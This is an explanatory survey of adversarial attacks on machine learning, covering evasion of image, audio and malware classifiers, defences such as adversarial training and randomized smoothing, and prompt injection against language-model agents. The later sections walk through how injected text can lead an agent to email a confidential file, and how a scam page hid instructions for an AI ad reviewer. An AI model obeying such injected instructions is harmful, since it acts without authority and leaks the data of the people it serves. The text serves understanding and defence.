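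Qin and colleagues dealt with the second problem by using auditory masking, in which a loud sound keeps people from hearing a quieter one close to it. They placed their changes where the recording would cover them. The attack still produced the chosen sentence every time, and a study with human listeners confirmed that the changes were effectively inaudible. They made less progress with playing the sound aloud. They designed changes that survived echoes and other distortions in a realistic simulation rather than in an actual room.

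Black-box attacks on speech models are also possible. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) added faint noise to short clips and got the label they wanted 87% of the time, without knowing the model's design or parameters. In 89% of cases, the noise didn't change what human listeners heard. Their target was a classifier, which only picks a label for each clip, and forcing one wrong label is easier than forcing a whole sentence.

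### Programs that must still run

Malware authors control every byte of the file they send, so they don't have to worry about lighting or echoes. But they have to keep the program working, whereas an image remains valid whatever values its pixels take. The usual measures of how large a change is are therefore of little use here, because a program still works after a million unused bytes are added, but changing one byte it needs can break it.

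Many malware classifiers read a list of features computed from a file, such as its size or the text it contains, instead of the raw file. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study of Windows malware, explains that attackers can still use gradients on these features if they can build a real file with the altered values. Often they can't, because the features depend on each other. For example, adding text to a file also makes it larger. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same objection to attacks on network intrusion detectors, which look for signs of hacking in internet traffic.

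In 2020, the security company McAfee noticed a sudden rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks files until the victim pays. According to MITRE, someone had used a program to produce many variants of it and upload them to VirusTotal, a site for sharing suspicious files. Some variants had been altered too carelessly to run, but they were still classified as the same ransomware.

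More careful attacks have worked. In 2021, researchers at the security company Kaspersky attacked one of its own malware classifiers, which ran on a remote server. They knew what features the classifier used but couldn't see its weights, so they trained a substitute model and used its gradients to alter malware while keeping the malware's harmful function. Most of the altered files evaded the real classifier.

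*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examined transfer attacks on another classifier in commercial use. At each step, the attack used the gradient to pick promising changes and then tried some of them. Trying more changes per step helped only a little, because the attack had already used the gradient to find the important ones. The study assumes that attackers who don't compute gradients would run much the same search but pick changes at random, in which case the gradient mainly saves the attacker time.

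### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues argued that real attackers mostly use simple tricks, and that security teams have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages. In July 2022, the company's system passed about 9,000 pages to human experts because it could not classify them with confidence. The vast majority of these were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks. According to MITRE's account of the case, the phishers had edited company logos by hand. The edits got past the system's logo comparison, but other parts of the system still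 caught the pages.

This evidence would miss a good gradient attack, because the researchers looked at pages that the system was unsure about. Such an attack would make the system confident in its wrong answer, as the network was with Goodfellow and colleagues' digits, so the page would have passed as legitimate and never reached the experts. An incident database has a similar problem, because victims may not notice a successful attack, and an altered file or image rarely shows how its maker chose the changes. When Apruzzese and colleagues addressed whether real attackers compute gradients in a 2023 talk on the paper, they answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

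MITRE's catalogue separates incidents, which really happened to a victim, from exercises by researchers. The table gives three of each.

| Target | Attacker | How the attacker made the input | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incidents** | | | |
| Face recognition at a Shanghai tax office, from 2018 | Two fraudsters | Hijacked the camera feed | They collected $77 million |
| ID.me identity checks, 2020–21 | One fraudster | Forged driving licences | He received at least $3.4 million |
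| Phishing page detector, 2022 | Unknown phishers | Edited logos by hand | The logo classifier failed, but the whole system did not |
| **Exercises** | | | |
| Proofpoint email filter, 2019 | Silent Break Security | Studied a substitute model | Malicious emails got through |
| Commercial face identification service, 2020 | MITRE | Computed a printed pattern on a substitute model | The service identified the wrong person |
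| Kaspersky malware classifier, 2021 | Kaspersky | Computed changes on a substitute model | Most altered files got through |

In the incidents, people used forgery, hijacked cameras and manual editing. The substitute models and computed patterns appear only in the exercises. Similarly, MITRE rates the maturity of manual modification as "Realized", but that of white-box, query and transfer attacks only as "Demonstrated". *A No-Defense Defense*, published in May 2026, repeats a statement by Apruzzese and colleagues that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade a network detector, but adds no new search for such evidence.

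Attacks carried out as exercises are weak evidence of what criminals do. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases that others had described as real-world attacks, most of them from MITRE's catalogue. It notes that academics carried out some of them without malice, and that it is often unclear who would have a motive for such attacks outside research. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, add that researchers often study a model on its own, although in practice it is one part of a larger system.

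Still, keeping a model's weights secret does not fully protect it. In a 2020 exercise, Microsoft's red team used a valid account to enter the company's network and copied a model and its training data. The team then prepared a white-box attack offline and used it successfully on the live service. A criminal who broke into a company's network by ordinary means could do the same.

Whether an evasion attack would be worth the trouble depends on its cost. Apruzzese and colleagues reason that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and forged licences were evidently good enough to steal millions. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's own labour.

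Attackers could turn from simple tricks to computed attacks if defenders learned to stop the tricks, or if better software made computed attacks easier. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* points out that gradient methods are automated and can produce adversarial examples in large numbers, which manual editing can't. For now, Apruzzese and colleagues see value even in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge of the system, since most real attackers are of that kind.

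## Defences for classifiers and what they guarantee

Researchers usually design defences against an attacker who has white-box access to the classifier and knows how the defence works, although most criminals may need only simple tricks. Evidence for a defence can come from experiments in which researchers tried and failed to break it, or from a proof that no change to the input within a given limit will alter the classifier's decision. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, has only experimental evidence.

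### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a minimum over the network's parameters of the worst-case loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|d\| \leq \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+d, y)\right]$$

Inside the brackets, the attacker picks the perturbation $d$ within the budget $\varepsilon$ that raises the loss $J$ the most. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this loss over labelled images, and the developer looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero gives ordinary training.

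In practice, the developer takes a small batch of images, runs projected gradient descent on each one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. The adjusted network has slightly different weak points, so the developer has to attack it again for the next batch. If the loss were nearly zero for every allowed perturbation of an image, no attack within the allowed limits could succeed on it. But projected gradient descent may not find the perturbation with the highest loss, so a low training loss does not guarantee that the network will resist untried attacks.

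Mądry and colleagues tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a max-norm budget of 8/255. (Colour values in image files are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so this budget lets each value change by up to 8, or about 3% of the range.) After ordinary training, their network classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly. After adversarial training, it classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 56.1% of images altered by a one-step attack. Accuracy fell to 50.0% under a 7-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without knowing how strong the attack was.

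Attacks were less effective without access to the weights. Adversarial examples made on a second network with the same adversarial training reduced accuracy to 64.2%. Examples made on a copy with ordinary training hardly worked, and accuracy stayed around 86%.

Adversarial training also needs larger networks, because the decision boundary has to avoid a box around each image instead of a single point. Some small networks trained this way learned to give every image the same label, although ordinary training of the same networks had worked well.

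### What robustness costs

Training against a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation per step as usual, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). One-step attacks need less computation, but Mądry and colleagues found that, with large perturbation budgets, networks trained on them resisted only the one-step attack and had no robustness against projected gradient descent.

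Researchers are still trying to make fast training reliable. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed about half the time, and adds a safeguard that prevented collapse in all four test runs on CIFAR-10. The resulting networks classified 50.45% of attacked images correctly. Only a multi-step method did better in the paper's comparison, and it required several times as much computation.

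Papers on robust models rarely report how well a comparable ordinary model does, so the loss of ordinary accuracy is easy to overlook. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the dataset and type of attack. About half of the comparisons used a similar design rather than the same one. With exact matches only, the range was 4.0 to 14.0 points.

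Whether a defence is worth the accuracy it loses on ordinary inputs depends on how often attacks occur. RobustBench lists an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 0% under attack. Its figures for Mądry and colleagues' defence are 87.14% and 44.04%, a loss of 7.64 points on unaltered images and a gain of 44.04 on attacked ones. If all errors are equally harmful, the defence reduces total errors only when more than about 15% of inputs are attacks. Few systems face that many, but an error chosen by an attacker may do far more harm than an accidental one.

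The trade-off between robustness and accuracy arises partly because a robust network has to give up the useful but fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues that found the trade-off to be inherent, but also later work arguing that the two can be reconciled.

At least some of the accuracy lost to adversarial training comes from having too few training images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) applied adversarial training to a vision transformer, an image classifier with the same basic design as most language models. With only the original CIFAR-10 training images, the model reached 77.2% accuracy on unaltered images and 56.9% under attack. When computer-generated images made up nine-tenths of the training mix, the figures rose to 94.4%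 and 73.8%. Both gains fit Schmidt and colleagues' argument about data shortage.

### Changes that the training did not include

Adversarial training prepares a network for the perturbations the developer chose to include. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel. It correctly classified at least 89% of digits attacked within that limit, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond it.

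The protection can also weaken when the size of a change to the input is measured differently. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, cite evidence that training only on max-norm attacks gives limited robustness under other measures. The loss is not always severe, since Mądry and colleagues' digit network also resisted fairly large Euclidean changes.

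In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, researchers further trained three networks on a set of photographs, half of which were overlaid with visible, semi-transparent geometric patterns. The networks became more robust to patterns with shapes not used in this training, but not to patterns with new colours. This matters for attacks like the stickers on stop signs, because the attacker chooses the shape and colour after the developer has finished training.

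### Defences that hide the gradient

Some defences block attacks by denying the attacker a useful gradient, but the adversarial examples remain. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the classifier. Moving a pixel from 0.54 to 0.541 has no effect, because both values round to 0.5. The gradient is therefore zero, and a search that follows it stops. But moving the pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, so the classifier receives a larger change than the attacker made. The classifier is as fragile as before, and an attacker could still find a successful change by trying different inputs or using a substitute model.

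Biggio and colleagues' first attack on neural networks had failed for a similar reason in 2013. Athalye and colleagues found that the design of many later defences caused the same problem, sometimes unintentionally. Besides operations such as rounding, they identified two other causes. Random changes to the input give a different gradient on every run, and very long chains of computation make the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow too large to use.

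They also listed signs that a test has failed because of a hidden gradient:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.
- Random sampling turns up adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.
- Raising the budget does not raise the success rate, or an unlimited budget does not bring it to 100%.

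An attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed, because they can replace it entirely. Limited changes can also be enough. Mądry and colleagues criticised a paper that tested only a one-step attack and reported 70% accuracy against changes of up to 0.7 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. If changes above 0.5 are allowed, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, which no classifier can label correctly.

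### Two rounds of re-tests

Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness to white-box attacks without proof. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the defences relied on hidden gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets the original papers had set. Under attack, the six fell to accuracies between 0% and 9%, not counting any adversarial training their inventors had added, and the seventh fell to 55%.

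The two defences that did not hide their gradients both used adversarial training. One kept 15% accuracy under attack. The other, Mądry and colleagues' method, kept 47% on CIFAR-10, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing that invalidated the original paper's claims.

One common response was to test defences more thoroughly. Adaptive attacks are designed or revised to defeat a particular defence, unlike static attacks, which are fixed in advance. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no inventors of defences tested them against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020.

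Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them. In most cases, they reduced accuracy under attack to that of an undefended baseline model. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one.

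Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so the failure of all 13 does not show how often defences fail in general. But they chose them before knowing the results and reported every case. They also found that adding adversarial training to a new defence often produced a less robust model than adversarial training alone. They explained that training with a weak attack does not prepare a model for a strong one.

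These re-tests show that a failed attack is weak evidence that a defence is secure, because a single successful attack is enough to break it. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence requires its own analysis.

### A proof from random noise

Randomized smoothing comes with a proof that no attack within a certain distance of the original image can succeed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) improved earlier versions of the proof. The method works with any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise for each pixel value comes from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ (sigma).

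Suppose the most common class receives a share $p_A$ of the answers and the runner-up a share $p_B$. The answer of the smoothed classifier then stays the same for every perturbation with a Euclidean norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

$\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the area under the curve to its left. For example, 90% of the area lies to the left of 1.28 and 10% to the left of −1.28. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, $p_A$ is 0.9 and $p_B$ is 0.1, the certified radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

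To see why the formula works, consider an attacker who moves the image by a distance $s$. The noisy copies move with it, but if $s$ is small compared with $\sigma$, most of the region they cover stays the same. In the worst case for the defender, all the copies that got the wrong answer lie on the side towards which the attacker moves. Cohen and colleagues proved that even then the top class keeps a share of at least

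$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{s}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ turns a point on the curve back into a share of the area. In the example above, an attacker who moves the image by 0.3 can reduce the top class's share from 90% to no less than about 75%. At a distance of 0.64 the share could fall to 50%, and beyond that the majority might change. The proof assumes nothing about how the original classifier works, so it applies to neural networks of any size. A larger radius cannot be guaranteed from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone.

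Cohen and colleagues trained the original classifier on noisy images because it has to recognise them. They tested smoothed classifiers on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. The certified accuracy in the table is the share of photographs that a classifier labelled correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one shown.

| Noise level (σ) | Ordinary accuracy | Certified radius | Certified accuracy |
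|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the photographs harder to recognise, so smoothing also trades accuracy for robustness.

### What the certificate leaves out

The radius limits only the Euclidean norm of the change to the image. Changing a single colour value from 0 to 1 exceeds a radius of 0.64, so the certificate would not cover a conspicuous sticker, or even most one-pixel shifts of a photograph.

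A certified radius also gives little protection against faint changes spread over a whole image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes all of them equally, a Euclidean norm of 0.64 allows only about 0.4/255 per value. RobustBench's max-norm budget for ImageNet allows 4/255 per value, nearly ten times as much.

Developers cannot calculate $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly for a neural network, so they estimate them from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image and accepted a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was too large. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. With this many samples, the certified radius cannot exceed about four times $\sigma$, even if every copy receives the same answer.

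Returning an answer without a radius is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the program gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this rule by moving an image close to the edge of its certified radius, where the vote may be nearly tied. The program would then often give no answer, even though the most likely class had not changed.

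The certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the smoothed classifier mistakes a dog for a cat, that mistake can also have a certified radius.

Other methods can prove robustness under the max norm, but they greatly reduce accuracy. RobustBench includes a 2020 network with 32.24% provable accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which classified only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

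### The best results in 2026

To compare defences fairly, the RobustBench leaderboard tests each one with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four white-box and black-box attacks. Developers could tune a defence to resist these particular attacks, so the paper that introduced the leaderboard also invites other researchers to submit results from adaptive attacks.

These submissions can change the ranking. MeanSparse, a modification to adversarially trained networks, scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An adaptive attack reduced its score to 73.10%, so the leading entry in April 2026 was a network by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.71%.

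The table gives the leading RobustBench results for three datasets and two results by Wu and colleagues that were not in the CIFAR-10 ranking or among the leaders for CIFAR-100. All budgets use the max norm.

| Dataset | Budget | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% (AutoAttack only) |
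| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% (AutoAttack only) |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% (AutoAttack only) |

On RobustBench, the gap between ordinary and robust accuracy is much larger for CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The ImageNet figure comes from Bunzel's July 2026 comparison and may be too high, because adaptive attacks reduced the accuracy of MeanSparse models by two to three points on both CIFAR datasets. Bunzel also noted that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024, so the leaderboard may not include the best recent work.

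### Whether scale can close the gap

Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 30 points since Mądry and colleagues' network, largely through bigger networks and more training images. To examine how far this could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted formulas that predict robustness from network size and the amount and quality of the data.

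The formulas predict that accuracy under attack will rise slowly and level off at about 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the advanced chips available in 2024. Their best network used a little over $10^{21}$. This extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain and assumes that training methods and network designs stay much the same.

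Wu and colleagues' later results fit the prediction of slow gains. Their smaller vision transformer reached 71.31% accuracy under attack after 2,000 passes through the training data, and a larger one reached 74.97% after 10,000.

Scale appears to help more against visible changes that are not tailored to the model. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found that a tenfold increase in model size lowered the average attack success rate by about 13 percentage points across 36 models. The attacks included patterns, added objects and changes of artistic style, and did not use the models' gradients. The result therefore provides little evidence of how well scale protects against a white-box attacker who searches for the most damaging small change.

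Even a perfect classifier might not score 100% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that had fooled their best network and estimated that human accuracy on attacked images would also level off near 90%. In about 10% of cases, the attack had changed the image so much that the original label no longer fitted. One picture of a horse, for instance, no longer looked like one to participants. The study was small, but it suggests that the benchmark counts some reasonable answers as errors. Bartoldson and colleagues proposed that future tests use only altered images that still match their labels.

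## How prompt injection works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats. In symbols, the model computes

$$P_\theta(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_n),$$

where $t_1$ to $t_n$ are the tokens so far and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Anything a developer or user wants the model to take into account has to be somewhere in this sequence, and so does any outside material it has to read.

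### One sequence for everything

The first chatbots dealt with a single user, but a conversation may now include content from many sources, according to OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*. The developer writes instructions, called the system prompt, that the user normally doesn't see. The user types a request, and the application adds web pages, emails or files. Software then joins all of this into one sequence and uses special tokens to mark where each part begins (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026). Nothing else separates the parts, and the model runs the same calculations on an email as on the developer's instructions.

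If the system prompt has 300 tokens, the user's request has 20, and the document it concerns has 5,000, the model receives 5,320 tokens. An outsider may have written the document, which makes up 94% of that input.

Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep form entries separate from the command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent because they only predict the next token. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

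Developers can label outside material as data or warn the model not to follow instructions in it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these measures as useful but not a hard security boundary. The labels and warnings are additional tokens in the model's input, and they work only to the extent that the model has learned in training to act on them.

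### A learned ranking of sources

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system that, unlike real ones, gives every program full access to the machine. It proposes training models to follow the more privileged source when instructions conflict.

OpenAI trains its models this way. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between system, developer, user and tool instructions, and its average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The model became less likely to follow the wrong source but still sometimes failed, whereas an operating system's access rules apply every time unless the software has a bug.

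Researchers can measure how well a model separates instructions from data by putting the same unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input and comparing the outputs. *ASIDE* (2025) does this with 9,160 instruction and data pairs. A model scores well if it carries out the extra instruction when it is in the instruction part and ignores it when it is in the data part.

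*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines models' internal values to find out why the separation fails. The researchers put markers for different sources around identical passages of web text and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from those values. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then marked real user messages as tool output, the label for material such as web pages. The classifier still gave an average probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, that they were user messages. The style of the text had affected the internal values more than the marker had.

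The same measurement predicted whether attacks would work. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a private file, keeping the command fixed and varying the text around it. Attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time when it rated the command most like user text. The relationship held even among attempts that used the same kind of surrounding text, which makes it less likely that the text was influencing the agent in some other way. The study covered four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so its results may not apply to the largest commercial models.

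### From a document to an unwanted email

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that carries out the actions the model requests. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a supplier's report. The agent can open files and send email from the employee's account. Someone has added a sentence to the report intended to make the agent send a confidential price list to an outside address.

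The program first gives the model the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools and the employee's request. The model then generates a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that specifies a tool and what to do with it. Here, the call is to open the report. The program opens the file and adds its contents to the sequence, which now contains both the employee's request and the attacker's instruction.

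The model then predicts what comes next. The employee's request makes a summary likely, but the added sentence raises the probability of a call to open the price list and email it. If the model generates that call, the program carries it out with the employee's permissions, because the call looks the same as one the employee wanted. The program confirms to the model that it sent the email, and the model may then write an accurate summary, so the employee may not notice anything wrong.

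The attacker doesn't need to know the format of a tool call. Hofer and colleagues point out that the sequence usually contains the format already, so the injected text only has to steer the model towards using it.

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone with less. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" and advises developers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If an agent that summarizes text cannot send email, an injected sentence might only spoil the summary. Developers can also limit which tool calls the program will carry out, whatever the model generates.

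Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so an attack may work on one reading of a document and fail on the next. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a paper led by researchers at the security company Gray Swan AI, describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include failed drafts, so they don't measure how likely a finished attack is to work.

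Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who gets many chances. If an injected instruction works on 2% of readings and agents read the page 100 times, it has about an 87% chance of working at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), assuming independent readings. In simulated office, banking and travel tasks, Hofer and colleagues' best automated attack on GPT-5 succeeded in 4.7% of runs, but with four separate attempts at each task, it succeeded at least once on 30% of them.

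### How it differs from a perturbed image

Hofer and colleagues write the attacker's problem as a search for the text $a$ that maximises

$$P_\theta(y^* \mid C(x, a)).$$

Here $x$ is everything in the sequence that the attacker doesn't control, $C$ inserts the attacker's text into it, and $y^*$ is the output the attacker wants. Attacks on image classifiers also search for a damaging input, but they limit the size of the change to $\varepsilon$, while this formula sets no limit.

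Changes to images are limited in size because the right answer depends on the image. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, the classifier should change its answer. But an agent should not email a price list to a stranger, no matter how long or strange the document is, so there is no natural limit on changes to the document. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this makes it hard to define a standard test problem or to build defences on a mathematical foundation. For example, a certificate like that of Cohen and colleagues covers only changes up to a given size. The paper also discusses the opposing view that small changes to images were always a simplified problem, and that researchers have now turned to the real one.

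An injected instruction can be plain to anyone who reads it, unlike the perturbation in an image, which is usually too faint for people to notice even though they see the same pixels as the model. The instruction goes unnoticed if nobody reads that part of the document, or if the attacker hides it from people but leaves it in the text that the model receives. In David C's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV that a recruiter's software will score.

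Perturbed images and prompt injections also cause different mistakes. A classifier that labels a perturbed image of a dog as a cat has misidentified what is in the picture. In a typical prompt injection, the model interprets the words correctly but acts on an instruction from someone with no authority to give it. This is closer to deceiving a person than to an optical illusion. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, or manipulating people into helping an attacker.

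An attacker who fools a classifier can only make it output one of its existing labels, whereas prompt injection can make an agent take any action its tools allow. The harm still depends on the system. A self-driving car that misreads a stop sign could kill someone, while an agent without tools may only write a misleading paragraph.

### Why gradient search is less reliable on text

Gradient search works well on images because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, and the gradient accurately predicts the effect of such small changes. Text cannot be changed so gradually. An attacker can replace "invoice" with "receipt" but cannot move 2% of the way from one word to the other.

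The model converts each token into a long list of numbers, so researchers can still compute a gradient. The gradient gives a direction in which to change these numbers, but almost none of the points in that direction correspond to a real token. The search has to jump to a real token that may be far away, where the gradient's prediction may no longer be accurate.

An attacker cannot try every possible sequence of tokens, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. One well-known gradient method queries the model about 256,000 times to optimise a sequence of that length, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025).

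Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested whether earlier text attacks were failing because models were robust or because the searches were weak. They first used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2, an older language model, produce an unlikely token, so they knew each test problem had a solution. They then ran the attacks on the same problems. The better attack failed on nearly 90% of them, and on about 70% when it could change ten times as many tokens.

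Carlini and colleagues also tried to make Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid toxic language, produce toxic text. The best text attack succeeded in 8% of cases. When they attacked models that accept images, including one that feeds images into Vicuna, gradient search on the pixels succeeded every time and needed only small changes. The low success rate on text is therefore weak evidence that the language model was robust.

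Hofer and colleagues' results suggest that gradient search has remained weak against agents. On a small open model, Qwen3-4B, it succeeded in 24.1% of runs, compared with 45.2% for a black-box search in which another language model wrote and revised the injections. In two of the four task areas, the researchers also replaced the gradient's suggestions with random ones. The random suggestions succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with 25% for the gradient's, so the gradient seems to have contributed little.

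The gradient attacks also worked on larger models of the same family, but they succeeded less than 1% of the time on GPT-5. An attacker who develops an attack on a small open model therefore can't count on it working against a leading commercial one.

Automated search usually produces the best attacks on image models. Nasr and colleagues report that skilled people routinely do better than automated search when attacking language models. Gradient search can still succeed on text, and in one of their tests it got past a jailbreak defence in 96% of cases. But it often misses attacks that exist, so its failure is poor evidence that a model is safe.

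### A scam page aimed at an AI reviewer

Some uses of prompt injection are also evasion attacks in the original sense. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported an example in December 2025 and described it in detail the following March. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes a web page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained hidden text, apparently meant to make an AI system that reviews advertisements approve it.

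An advertisement reviewer is a classifier with two classes, approve and reject. Like the spammer who adds "meeting" to an email, the scammer added material to make the system accept something it should reject, without changing the advertisement people would see. The spammer has to find words that the filter associates with legitimate email, but when the reviewer is a language model, the scammer can write an instruction to approve the page.

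Unit 42 counted 24 attempts on this page to inject essentially the same instruction, hidden and worded in different ways. The repetition helps the scammer because a security filter might catch most versions but still let one through to the model.

Unit 42 calls the case the first real-world "bypass" of AI advertisement review, but also says it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed reviewer. The hidden text is good evidence of what the scammer wanted. To show that it worked, an investigator would need records of an AI reviewer receiving the text and approving the page. The investigator would also need to check whether the same reviewer rejected the page without the text, since a weak reviewer might have approved the scam anyway.

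Unit 42 also had little information about which techniques worked in its wider collection of injections found on websites, some of them written by criminals, so it ranked the severity of these cases by what the attacker was trying to achieve. One injection, on a personal site, tried to make AI recruitment software rate the site's owner highly. Another was in plain view at the bottom of a page on a site impersonating a betting company.

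## What the open-source prompt injection tools do

Unit 42 could not see how any AI reviewer responded to the scam page, but developers who attack their own systems can see the responses. Several free tools automate this testing, which is called red-teaming when the system's owner has agreed to it. Most also test for weaknesses besides prompt injection, such as jailbreaks and leaks of private data.

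### From classifier libraries to prompt scanners

Researchers who attack image classifiers have long shared their methods as software libraries. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which IBM released in 2018, includes the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and many other attacks and defences. A tester supplies a classifier, an input and a limit on how much the input can change, and gets back an altered input. The tester can then easily check whether the attack worked by seeing whether the classifier's label changed.

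In 2021, Microsoft released Counterfit, a tool that automated attacks on older kinds of machine-learning systems. Microsoft (2024) explained that Counterfit did not suit generative AI, so its red team built a new tool, PyRIT. A language model can reply with any text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, so a testing tool needs some way to decide from the reply whether the attack succeeded.

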